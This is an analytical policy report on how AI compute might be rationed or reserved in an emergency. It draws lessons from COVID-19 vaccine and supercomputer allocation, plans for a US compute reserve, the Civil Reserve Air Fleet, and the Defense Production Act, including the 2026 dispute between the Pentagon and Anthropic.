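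Rich countries had mostly bought their own doses before either rule could have much effect. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, and that about half were for high-income countries with 14% of the world's people. COVAX could distribute only the doses it bought or was given. It depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports in March 2021 when its own epidemic surged. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. No body adopted the Fair Priority Model for the world's supply. But the early buyers' money paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so without it there would have been fewer doses to share. The Fair Priority Model also let governments keep some doses for their own people, but only until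 they had the virus under control.

Compute is already in a similar position, because five American companies own most of the world's AI chips and long contracts commit much of that capacity to particular customers before any emergency. A country without large data centres could have the strongest claim under any fair rule, and still nobody would be obliged to serve it. An agreement to share compute would have to reserve some capacity while chips are fairly easy to rent, because a government facing an attack on its power grid will be tempted to stop exports, as India did with vaccines.

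### Who would claim to be "defensive" or "critical"

CISA, whose list covered 70% of the workforce, is also the US government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, so it would be an obvious choice to write a list for compute. It would face the same kind of petitions. Security companies and banks scanning their own code would ask to count as defensive. An AI lab might ask the same for its next training run, arguing that defenders need the strongest model available. Payment firms, delivery apps and any chatbot company with a hospital among its customers would call themselves critical. The category of safety research could be stretched, as laboratory research was in the drug companies' petition, to include both a team studying the suspect model and a team refining how a product refuses requests.

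The six-foot test suggests a way to resist. It was crude, but an outsider could check the answer, and it removed nearly two-thirds of the claimants. A job might count as defensive work if it finds or repairs flaws in software that other organisations run, and if those organisations will get the results within a day. That would exclude the lab's training run and most of what the bank wants. A service might count as critical if people would be in danger within 24 hours of the job stopping and staff have no manual fallback. In both cases the label should expire when the job ends. Otherwise a company that once repaired a hospital's software could keep its priority for years.

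Officials should also fix the amount of compute for each category before they decide who is in it. CISA's original list grew easily because adding a member took nothing from the others. With a fixed amount, every dubious entrant would take chips from existing members, who would have a reason to object and the technical knowledge to do it well. They might also keep out deserving newcomers, as could have happened to the waste industry, so someone without a stake should hear those appeals. Publishing all the petitions would help, since weak claims, such as those about scented candles, tend to fail under public scrutiny.

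Any trial run of a list should cover several levels of supply. Stanford could have found its mistake in an afternoon this way. The list also needs a rule for capacity that a high-ranking claimant isn't ready to use. An opened vaccine vial lasts for hours, but a chip's time is lost as soon as it sits idle, so it would be worth having a standby queue from the start, filled with useful jobs that can start and stop at short notice.

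## Supercomputers for COVID-19 research and the plans for a US compute reserve

In March 2020, scientists asked for supercomputers to study COVID-19, and within days organisers in the United States and Europe began giving projects free machine time. These schemes are probably the closest precedent for allocating compute in an emergency. However, they supported only research that the teams would publish, and nobody seems to have measured how much they helped. American officials then designed a permanent compute reserve, but in 2024 they had still not settled its purpose. By 2026 OpenAI, a Space Force officer and a Washington think tank were proposing new ways to guarantee the government or the military enough AI chips.

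### A consortium in a week

At first, organisations offered computing help separately, so researchers had to know which ones to ask. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American research, opened its computers to COVID-19 work. Google offered $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute, and Amazon and Microsoft had their own programmes.

*The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is an account by the people who brought these efforts together. IBM began discussing a shared pool of computing power on 11 March, and its research director, Dario Gil, took the idea to the White House on 17 March. The NSF quickly joined, as did the Department of Energy, which ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers. President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first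 project started on 26 March.

Without waiting for lawyers, the members agreed to a short statement of intent. They would provide machines and staff free of charge, accept the risks without holding each other liable, and not try to influence or restrict one another. They also borrowed an application system that the NSF already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year. This was probably the main reason they could move so fast, because the forms, the software and the people who knew how to run a review were already in place.

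Within several months the consortium had 43 members, including cloud companies, universities, national laboratories and foreign computing centres. Their machines had a combined speed of over 600 petaflops, or 600,000 trillion calculations a second. The machines contained more than 50,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on.

### From proposal to machine

Amanda Randles's team at Duke University wanted to simulate how air flows through a ventilator shared by patients whose lungs have different levels of resistance. A team like hers applied through the consortium's website, and scientific reviewers judged the proposal on five criteria:

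1. how much the work could help the response to COVID-19
2. whether the technical approach was feasible
3. whether the work needed a supercomputer
4. whether the team knew how to use one
5. how much computing the work would take.

Reviewers sent the proposals they recommended to a second committee, which included representatives of the machines' owners. This committee matched each project to a suitable machine, and researchers could ask for one they already knew. Each team then went through the owner's usual sign-up process, the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. The organisers had expected sign-up to be slow, but it typically took a day or two. The Duke team ran its model on Microsoft's cloud and used the results to apply for emergency approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

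Formally, scientists judged merit and the computers' owners judged fit, a little like the hospital rule that separates the triage officer from the treating doctor. But the same two people, one from a university supercomputing centre and one from a national laboratory, led both committees, and Gil of IBM chaired the board above them. This overlap mattered little while the owners were donating time on their machines for research that everyone could read. In an AI emergency, a cloud company that controlled the matching could steer the best chips to its own customers.

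By October 2021 the consortium had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, according to *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a plan from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy. Brase and colleagues later counted over 200 proposals and 115 projects. By either count, more than half of the proposals got computing time. The reviewers seem to have judged whether each proposal was good enough, rather than which of two good proposals should get the last machine. The consortium published no weights for its five criteria, but weights matter much less when there is enough compute for most of the proposals that pass. Its record is therefore better evidence about how to distribute compute quickly than about how to ration it.

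In November 2020 the consortium shifted its focus to projects likely to help patients within six months, such as testing combinations of existing drugs or using large clinical datasets to learn how patients respond to the disease. That deadline was sensible when the pandemic was killing thousands of people a day, but a similar one in an AI emergency would exclude much safety research.

### Europe's fast track

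The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) shares out time on the continent's largest supercomputers. Its scientific committee began work on an emergency call on 21 March 2020. *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (López, Del Debbio and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed.

| | American consortium | PRACE fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 200 by early 2022 | 80 in four months |
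| Accepted | Over 115 | Fewer than half |
| Speed | Usually a day or two to get onto a machine after matching | About a week to allocate time, compared with five months for a normal decision |
| Compute | Over 600 petaflops on offer, with no common record of how much projects used | Half a billion core hours (one processor core running for one hour) over six months |
| Condition | Open, publishable research | Open results and data |

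PRACE had less to give and was more selective. Its emergency projects received core hours at about 40% of the rate of an ordinary call, which awards 2.5 billion over a year. Seventeen teams wanted to do docking, a computer search for molecules that might stick to the virus's proteins. Docking produces many false hits, so the committee required laboratory tests of the results, and it accepted only six of the teams.

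It also decided not to fund more than one project for the same work. López and colleagues admit that this could favour whoever applied first over whoever was best prepared, the same weakness that Persad and colleagues found in first come, first served. A rule against duplication would need an exception for defensive security, because two teams that search the same code by different methods may each find a flaw that the other misses.

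The committee had to watch for projects that used the pandemic as an easy way to get supercomputer time, which López and colleagues call "opportunistic science". It sent some of these to the ordinary queue. This is gentler than rejection, and it would suit an AI lab whose "defensive" training run is useful but could wait until next month. PRACE also relaxed its technical requirements, which normally include using at least 35 million core hours, and redirected some less prepared teams to national machines.

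### What the organisers got wrong

The consortium's machines were already in use before the pandemic. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledges that diverting them delayed other science, and that the emergency put a heavy load on staff. It also worries about the effect on long-term competitiveness. But the scientists who lost machine time do not appear to have had any formal say, and nobody seems to have published a list of the work they had to postpone, which makes the harm from reallocation easy to overlook.

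Health agencies joined late, and the Council thought that working earlier with the National Institutes of Health, the CDC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could have made the consortium more useful to patients. Biologists and drug researchers applied quickly because they already knew how to use supercomputers. Groups working on patient care had the most direct way to help soon, but according to Brase and colleagues they were less successful because they had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data and had poor links to front-line medicine. López and colleagues noticed the same problem in epidemiology.

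So the people with the most urgent work were often the least ready to use the machines. Judging teams on their experience, the consortium's fourth criterion, makes sense if the aim is to avoid wasting machine time, but it also favours teams that were already well equipped. A water utility that has never rented a thousand chips would score badly. It would be better to lend the utility an engineer along with the chips.

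The consortium supported only open research because its members had no formal agreements about secrecy or intellectual property. The Council's list of excluded work includes cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, disaster relief, defence and much private work on treatments. For an AI emergency, this exclusion is the most serious gap in the scheme. It would have ruled out defensive security, since a team that has just found a flaw in hospital software cannot publish it until the hospitals have installed a fix.

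The benefit of the supercomputers is also hard to measure. By the end of 2021 the American projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products. One team in Tennessee identified three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious, and two of the compounds it found went into clinical trials. Brase and colleagues nonetheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". López and colleagues say the effect of the European call is "still difficult to measure". They add that nobody should expect a miracle from a few months of calculations, because a simulation is often only the first step towards a drug.

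Neither group compared its projects with what would have happened without the extra machine time. The Americans could not say how much each machine had contributed, because they had no time to connect the members to a common accounting system. A modest evaluation would still have been possible in Europe, where PRACE turned down more than 40 proposals, some because they overlapped with others rather than because they were bad. Researchers could have followed the rejected teams for two years and checked whether they did worse than the accepted ones.

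### The blueprint for a reserve

In a 2021 blueprint, the National Science and Technology Council proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a standing coalition of experts and owners of computers, software and data. To save time in the next crisis, members would sign agreements in advance and practise together at least once a year.

A program office would run the reserve and set triggers for starting and ending emergency operation in foreseeable crises. It could also request activation for a crisis that met none of the triggers. A separate federal body would approve each activation and the policies for allocating the machines, so the office could not declare an emergency on its own. After an emergency, the office would manage the return to normal work, record the outcomes and change the procedures that had failed.

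The Council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software linking the machines another $2 million. The largest cost would be extra capacity, equal to about 20% of what an agency spends on computing. For example, an agency planning to buy a machine with 1,000 processors could use the reserve's money to buy 1,200. In a normal year it could use all of them for its ordinary science, but in an emergency it would have to hand over far more than the extra 200. The extra capacity in effect compensates the agency in advance for interruptions to its work, which is fairer to its scientists than what happened in 2020.

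The blueprint has large gaps, however. It contains no actual triggers and no rule for choosing between urgent projects. Users would have to plan to release their data and code to the public, although the Council also wanted the reserve to serve cybersecurity and defence. When the government asked for comments, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer maker that belonged to the consortium, warned that a crisis might knock out some of the reserve's own machines. It also said that owners should not be able to opt out once somebody needs what they have pledged. That rule would make the reserve much more reliable but much less attractive to join.

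### The exercise of August 2024

On 21 August 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that works for the White House, brought together 20 experts to discuss how the reserve would handle two hypothetical disasters (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*). In one, a terminal at Cove Point spills liquefied natural gas into Chesapeake Bay. In the other, Mount Rainier erupts in Washington State. For the eruption, the participants considered what people would need from the reserve one week later and six months later.

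The participants wrote notes on how to choose between requests. Several put the safety of human life first. One wanted "actionable information" rather than things that would be nice to know. Others asked who needed the answer and by when, whether the team had handled large amounts of data before, and whether the job could run elsewhere. For the period six months after the eruption, participants wrote about economic effects, cost-benefit analysis and whether a project would finish in time to affect decisions about rebuilding.

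These are good questions, and the one about running a job elsewhere would be particularly useful for commercial customers, who can sometimes buy from another cloud. But the participants did not weigh them against each other, so an officer with one free machine would still have to choose between saving lives in the first week and learning how to rebuild. The change in the notes over six months suggests one answer: let the ranking change as the crisis goes on. Most safety research might then rank below urgent repairs in the first days and above them a few weeks later.

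Cohen and Patel found that the participants had not settled what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and the reserve could not start up for all of them, but the participants did not want to keep it only for something as large as COVID-19. They also disagreed about whether it should only support research or also help with operations, such as planning evacuation routes. This matters for allocating compute because a research-only reserve would exclude a hospital that needs its dispatch system running tonight.

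The main obstacle was legal. Participants thought that staff could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting an agency the authority to share its machines could take months, even during a crisis, and might require a new law or a presidential order. NASA would need emergency authority to admit new users, and only people with security clearances could run jobs on the Defense Department's supercomputers. The question of who would decide when to trigger the reserve, and who would set the threshold, appears in one note and was still open three years after the blueprint.

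The organisers chose to focus on government bodies, so no cloud company or AI lab took part. Neither scenario was a cyberattack, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, was not on the list of participants. We can therefore learn much more from the exercise about federal law than about how the reserve would cope with the kind of emergency this report considers.

A pilot office existed in 2024, but the reserve was not yet operating. The latest public document about the reserve appears to be Cohen and Patel (2025), *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response*, a short summary of the exercise. It is unclear whether the pilot office still exists in December 2026, and there seems to be no record of anyone activating the reserve.

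### The 2026 proposals

In 2026, the argument for a reserve shifted from disasters to war. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the American military's classified AI work grew by 89% in a month during the first 38 days of its campaign against Iran. Daily use rose more than 40-fold and peaked at 20 billion tokens. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes a retired general who thought a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic".

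The growth is striking, but 20 billion tokens a day, or about 230,000 a second, is not much for a large commercial AI service. If those figures are right, the military was probably shorter of chips that could safely run secret work than of chips in general.

On 26 May Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for "strategic compute", a dedicated and ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff. He wants the government to control the compute used for national security. He argues that AI models improve within months while new data centres take much longer, so defenders could still be preparing for one model when the next arrives. He gives the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had the Venado supercomputer.

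Lehane compares the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, though he concedes some differences. An important one is that oil keeps for years, whereas nobody can store unused chip time, and chips soon fall behind newer ones. Lehane partly allows for this by asking for compute that the government can refresh.

OpenAI would gain from the plan because it sells models, and a government with its own chips would need models to run on them. The letter also promotes the company's programme for giving vetted defenders its strongest cyber models. Lehane could still be right about the delay in building data centres, but Congress should probably not let a model company decide how much compute the government needs.

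Seven weeks earlier, Carroll (2026), a Space Force major, had argued against a government stockpile in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*. She thinks chips in classified data centres would sit idle between crises, push up prices for everyone else and perhaps still not be enough in a war with China. She would instead let the military run classified work in commercial data centres under emergency conditions defined in advance. Software would control access to the data and ensure none of it was left there afterwards. The Special Competitive Studies Project made a similar proposal in August, in which the government would inspect and certify the data centres in peacetime.

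In June, a member of the House of Representatives submitted a more modest proposal to the House Rules Committee (2026). The amendment would have the Pentagon plan how to work with AI developers and the owners of compute clusters in an acute national security crisis. Such a plan would be useful even if Congress never funded a reserve, because officials might not currently know whom to contact.

### Aircraft on call

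Carroll and the think tank both take the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as their model. American airlines sign contracts that pledge particular aircraft to the military, but they keep flying them commercially until the military calls. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains the procedure. The military first asks for volunteers. If too few come forward, the head of US Transportation Command can activate the fleet with the approval of the Secretary of War, in one of three stages:

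| Stage | Purpose | 
|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief |
| II | A major war in one region |
| III | National mobilisation |

Airlines must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage. They still operate the aircraft themselves and may refuse a task because of operational risk. Military inspectors check an airline's aircraft, crews and maintenance before it gets a contract, and the military reviews each airline every six months.

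In return, airlines that take part get preference for the military's peacetime business. This incentive works only while there is enough of that business. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CRAFting a New Structure* reports that the Air Force had to rethink the arrangement as freight to and from Afghanistan declined. The scheme has lasted, though, and the magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) reports that it played a large part in carrying aid to Ukraine and Israel.

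Most of this would carry over to compute fairly well. The stages are a good model for triggers, because the government should not be able to take as much compute in a small crisis as in a war. Inspecting data centres beforehand would avoid the delays that participants in the 2024 exercise feared. A cloud company could pledge a number of chips, keep renting them out, and receive government contracts or a fee in return.

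A cloud company that pledges chips may already have committed them to an AI lab under a multi-year lease, a problem airlines mostly do not have. The pledge would be worth little unless the lease allowed interruption, and the lab would presumably want a lower rent for accepting that. Companies should negotiate such clauses when they sign new leases, because during an emergency the lab would be in a strong position to refuse.

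### Idle chips or chips on call

Keeping chips idle is very expensive. Suppose the government wants 10,000 chips for a two-week emergency that happens once every two years. At $10 per chip per hour, roughly SpaceX's rate in late 2026, renting them and leaving them idle until the emergency would cost about $1.75 billion over the two years. If the government instead paid cloud companies 5% of the normal rent over the two years for the right to call on the same chips, plus three times the normal rent during the emergency so that the companies could compensate the customers they displace, the total would be about $190 million. Even if the companies demanded 50% instead of 5%, this would cost little more than half as much as keeping chips idle.

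Commercial clouds are also much larger. The whole COVID-19 consortium had roughly one graphics processor for each older chip that Anthropic alone gave up in late 2026. A reserve built from federal supercomputers would have trouble supplying enough compute for even one large search for flaws in the world's software.

But chips on call could fail when the government most needs them. A notice period of 24 to 72 hours is acceptable for moving troops, but too slow for a computer worm that can do much of its damage in the first day. The emergency might also be an attack on the clouds themselves. Carroll accepts that software controls are imperfect and thinks the risk may be worth taking for speed. This is reasonable in a sudden war, but much less so when the emergency is a flaw in the software meant to protect the secrets. The right to refuse is another weakness, because a company with angry customers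 can easily claim an operational risk as a reason to refuse.

A small, publicly controlled pool of chips would cover some of these cases, as long as it did not depend on the same clouds. It would need only enough chips for the first two or three days, and the government could keep them busy with research that can stop at a few minutes' notice, much as the 2021 blueprint intended. Safety research would be a good use for them in normal times, though some of it would have to keep running during an emergency, particularly if officials needed to know whether a model was dangerous. The much larger on-call supply would then take over as companies freed their chips.

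The rules on who may use a compute reserve matter as much as its size. Carroll's proposal and the think tank's are for the military, and Lehane's is for the federal government, with national security first. None of them guarantees compute to a hospital or to an independent team testing a suspect model. They could even end up worse off, because every chip the military calls up comes out of the supply they share with everyone else. If Congress pays for such contracts, it should use them to reserve a share for civilian emergencies and give someone outside the military the power to call on it.

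## The Defense Production Act: government power to move orders up the queue

A compute reserve takes years to arrange, but the US government can already put its orders ahead of other customers'. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a federal agency can require a company to fill a contract before its other work, and the president can direct how companies share out scarce goods and services. These powers probably cover renting AI chips. They are much less likely to cover how a company trains its models or what it lets customers do with them, a question that arose in February 2026 when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The priority system also has very few levels, so a cloud company might know that it had to serve the government first but not which government request was most urgent.

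### Two powers and an expiry date

Congress passed the Act at the start of the Korean War, modelling it on Second World War laws. According to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), four of its seven original parts, called titles, ended in 1953. These included the power to requisition property, so the government cannot use the Act to seize a data centre. Title I survives and gives the president two powers. The priorities power lets the president require a company to accept an order and perform it ahead of others. The allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence.

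Agencies use the first power all the time. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, counts more than 300,000 uses a year by the Defense Department alone. Allocation is rare, and the Commerce Department's rules describe three kinds of allocation order:

| Order | Effect | Possible use in a compute shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | A company holds back capacity for priority orders that have not arrived yet | A cloud company keeps 5% of its chips free for emergency jobs |
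| Directive | A company must do something or stop doing it | A lab pauses a training run so that others can use the chips |
| Allotment | A programme may use only a fixed amount | No single agency may take more than 2,000 chips |

A set-aside reserves a share of supply, and a directive could force reallocation. The president can control the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot meet defence needs any other way without causing real hardship. Chip time is more like a service than a material, so this limit might not protect cloud customers.

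Most of the Act is temporary. Congress extended it in December 2025, but only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill then moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill, as Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times and will probably do so again, but as of 5 December 2026 the Title I powers were due to expire in six days. Neenan and Nicastro note that the powers also lapsed from October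 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War.

A bill before the House would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the president could use Title I only after a declaration of a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. The new condition would be a weak trigger, because the president can declare a national emergency without anyone's approval.

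### One order for 10,000 chips

Suppose CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, wants 10,000 chips for six days to search hospital software for a flaw. Presidents have divided the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. The Department of Health and Human Services has those over health resources, and a regulation reproduced by Lexaris leaves "all other materials, services, and facilities" to the Commerce Department. That presumably includes compute. Commerce lets other departments place priority orders under its rules, including Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. In 2014 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the system to emergency preparedness and to protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so the order need not have a military purpose.

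CISA's order would carry one of the two ratings in *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, DX or DO. DX orders come before DO orders, which come before unrated orders, and all orders with the same rating have equal priority. The Pentagon's leaders reserve DX for their most important programmes, such as missile defence, so CISA's order would almost certainly be rated DO.

The order must state its rating and a delivery date, carry a signature, and tell the supplier that the rules are binding. The cloud company must then accept it, even if it has already promised the capacity to unrated customers. According to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, the company may not charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. At $10 per chip per hour, CISA would pay about $14.4 million.

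The normal timetable would be too slow in an emergency. GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012) gives suppliers 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the agency can set a shorter limit in the order, and the 2014 rules allowed limits as short as six hours once a disaster had struck.

A supplier must refuse an order that it cannot fill by the requested date, and offer the earliest date it can. It must also refuse if accepting would delay an order of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted. It may refuse if the customer will not accept its usual terms of sale, if it does not supply the service, or if it keeps the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. A company with a private research cluster that it never rents out could therefore have grounds to refuse an order from CISA, and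 the government would need an allocation directive to reach those chips. This is awkward, since capability research on private clusters is some of the work that could most safely stop.

If the cloud company accepts, it delays unrated customers only as much as it must to meet CISA's date. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, because a company that buys parts for a rated order must put the same rating on that purchase (SkyWater Technology, *Summary of DPAS Requirements*, 2025). Foreign suppliers do not have to comply.

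The Act gives displaced customers no compensation, and they cannot successfully sue the cloud company for damages that result from obeying the order. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets to Eastern Air Lines late, partly because military work came first. A jury awarded the airline about $24 million, but in 1976 an appeals court overturned the award and held that the protection could cover even informal government requests for priority. This protection is fair to the supplier, which had no choice, but harsh on a customer who may have been running something important on those chips. Companies can ask Commerce for relief because of hardship, but a small hospital might not learn why its service had stopped until the six days were over.

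A company that deliberately disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison for the person responsible, or both. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company, so the prison term and the government's ability to get a court order probably matter more.

The system works worst when several agencies want the same chips. If CISA, the Energy Department and an army cyber unit hold conflicting DO orders, the company first fills the one with the earliest delivery date or, if the dates are the same, the one it received first. An agency with a fast purchasing office would get its chips before one with a more urgent problem. Persad and colleagues saw the same flaw in first come, first served.

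### Ventilators, vaccines and masks

During the pandemic, the government used both powers for civilian needs. On 27 March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, and in April the health department placed a rated order for 30,000 of them, for $489 million, with delivery due by the end of August. New York's worst weeks were long past by then. A rating moves an order to the front of the queue, but a car company still needs time to start making ventilators. The power suits compute better, because the chips are already running and the supplier only has to change whose work they do.

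Baker calls the government's use of the Act in 2020 hesitant. By mid-July, CNN was reporting that officials had used their powers sparingly while health workers still lacked masks and gowns. In the second half of the year, officials used priority ratings 18 times to steer raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration prepared companies for the Act's use, asked them what they needed, and used ratings to help Merck make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker sees this friendlier approach as a lesson for AI.

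These orders displaced other patients. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease, which can damage sight, because the factory that filled its vials had to make COVID-19 vaccines first. Supply did not resume until the following spring. Patients went without the drug because it shared a factory with the vaccines, not because anyone had decided that they mattered less. A cloud company's customers could lose their chips in the same way if the company received a rated order.

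Rated orders also displaced orders from abroad. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, on which COVAX depended, publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. The United States had no formal ban, but American suppliers had to fill rated orders for American vaccines before they could supply the institute. In June the administration removed the ratings from three vaccines it was not yet using, which let their suppliers decide which customers to serve first.

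The limits on exporting protective equipment were more direct. In April 2020 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without its approval. 3M, a large maker of respirators, had already warned that cutting off Canada and Latin America would have humanitarian consequences and might lead other countries to retaliate. FEMA made exceptions, including one for manufacturers that had existing export agreements and had sold at least 80% of their output in the United States over the previous year.

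An 80% rule would be a reasonable starting point for compute, because it protects the domestic supply without abandoning every foreign customer. Stopping exports of compute would be much easier than stopping masks at a port, since an engineer in Virginia could cut off a hospital in Nairobi with a few commands.

Outsiders had trouble following how agencies were using the Act. In November 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for more openness about it. Baker concludes that the government never used the Act in a "strategic and transparent manner".

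### Cloud capacity as a service

The Act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of services includes work needed for the use of a critical technology. Baker thinks the government could give its own needs priority in cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis. No court seems to have ruled on this, but renting out chips is a standard commercial service with a price list. Agencies use the Act every day to issue orders similar to one that would require a company to rent chips to one customer before another.

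Every use of the Act must also promote "national defense", which Congress has widened over the years to include energy production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. This wider definition has let presidents use the Act to keep gas and electricity flowing to California, rebuild Puerto Rico's power system after a hurricane, and relieve a shortage of baby formula (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

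Given that record, defensive security should qualify easily. So should a critical service, at least while someone is protecting or repairing it, although a hospital would probably need a federal agency to sponsor its order. Safety research is less clear. Testing a suspect model used to protect the power grid would count as protecting infrastructure, but a study of whether next year's models might deceive their users probably would not, unless an official read the definition broadly.

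Officials have stretched the meaning of "national defense" before. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. The complaint is mainly about subsidies under Title III, a different part of the Act, but it applies to priorities too. If officials stretch the term to cover safety research, AI labs will ask them to include training runs as well.

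Even under the widest definition, buying capacity first is different from controlling what a company makes. An agency that orders 10,000 chips is asking for the same thing as any other customer, only sooner. If it tells a lab to train a model differently, it is asking for a new product. An order not to release a model is not a purchase, and would have to rest on a very broad reading of the allocation power. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to make developers share safety test results, but this only required them to provide information, and President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

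### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The nearest thing to a test of these limits was a dispute over contract terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff were already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or he might instead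 use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over the military, and that other AI companies had not asked for one. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

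The Pentagon could have made a respectable case under the Act. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon could therefore have argued that it wanted a service Anthropic already sold, without two clauses. But a supplier may refuse a rated order from a customer who rejects its usual terms, and the military's contract had contained those clauses from the beginning. If the Pentagon had also demanded a model retrained without safety limits, Anthropic could have replied that it did not supply one. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told Grantham-Philips that no government had ever used the Act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe or "to dictate its terms of service". He expected the government to lose in court.

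No judge had to decide that question. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August the district court ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. It cited the earlier threat as evidence, because treating Anthropic as essential to national security was hard to reconcile with treating it as a saboteur. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington had already declined in April to suspend a separate designation. After the August ruling, a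 senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

The limits of the Act remain untested, though its text and history favour a narrow reading. An official who needs chips in an emergency would be wise to request only that. A company would have little to object to in a rated order for ordinary cloud capacity, but an order that also tried to change the rules for using a model could be held up in court until the emergency was over.

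### Letting rivals agree

Rated orders go to one company at a time, but dividing compute well might require several companies to plan together. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic met to decide which of them would pause its research and whose customers would wait. Even if they meant well, a court might find that they had restricted output and divided up customers, which antitrust law forbids competitors to do.

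The Act offers a way round this. The president, or an official acting for him, first finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Officials then consult companies at meetings that the government runs and records, and draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. A company later sued under antitrust law can defend itself by showing that it acted within the agreement. It has a similar defence against claims for breach of contract if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement in an emergency, which would matter a great deal to a cloud company facing claims from its customers.

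The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a finding, in almost exactly these words, that President Trump made in June 2026 to deal with the munitions shortage caused by the Iran war. No such agreement for compute seems to exist, and drawing one up after an attack had begun would take too long. FEMA's agreement with medical suppliers, for example, took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. Congress has made the antitrust protection permanent, so it will remain in force if the rest of the Act lapses, unlike the power to issue rated orders.

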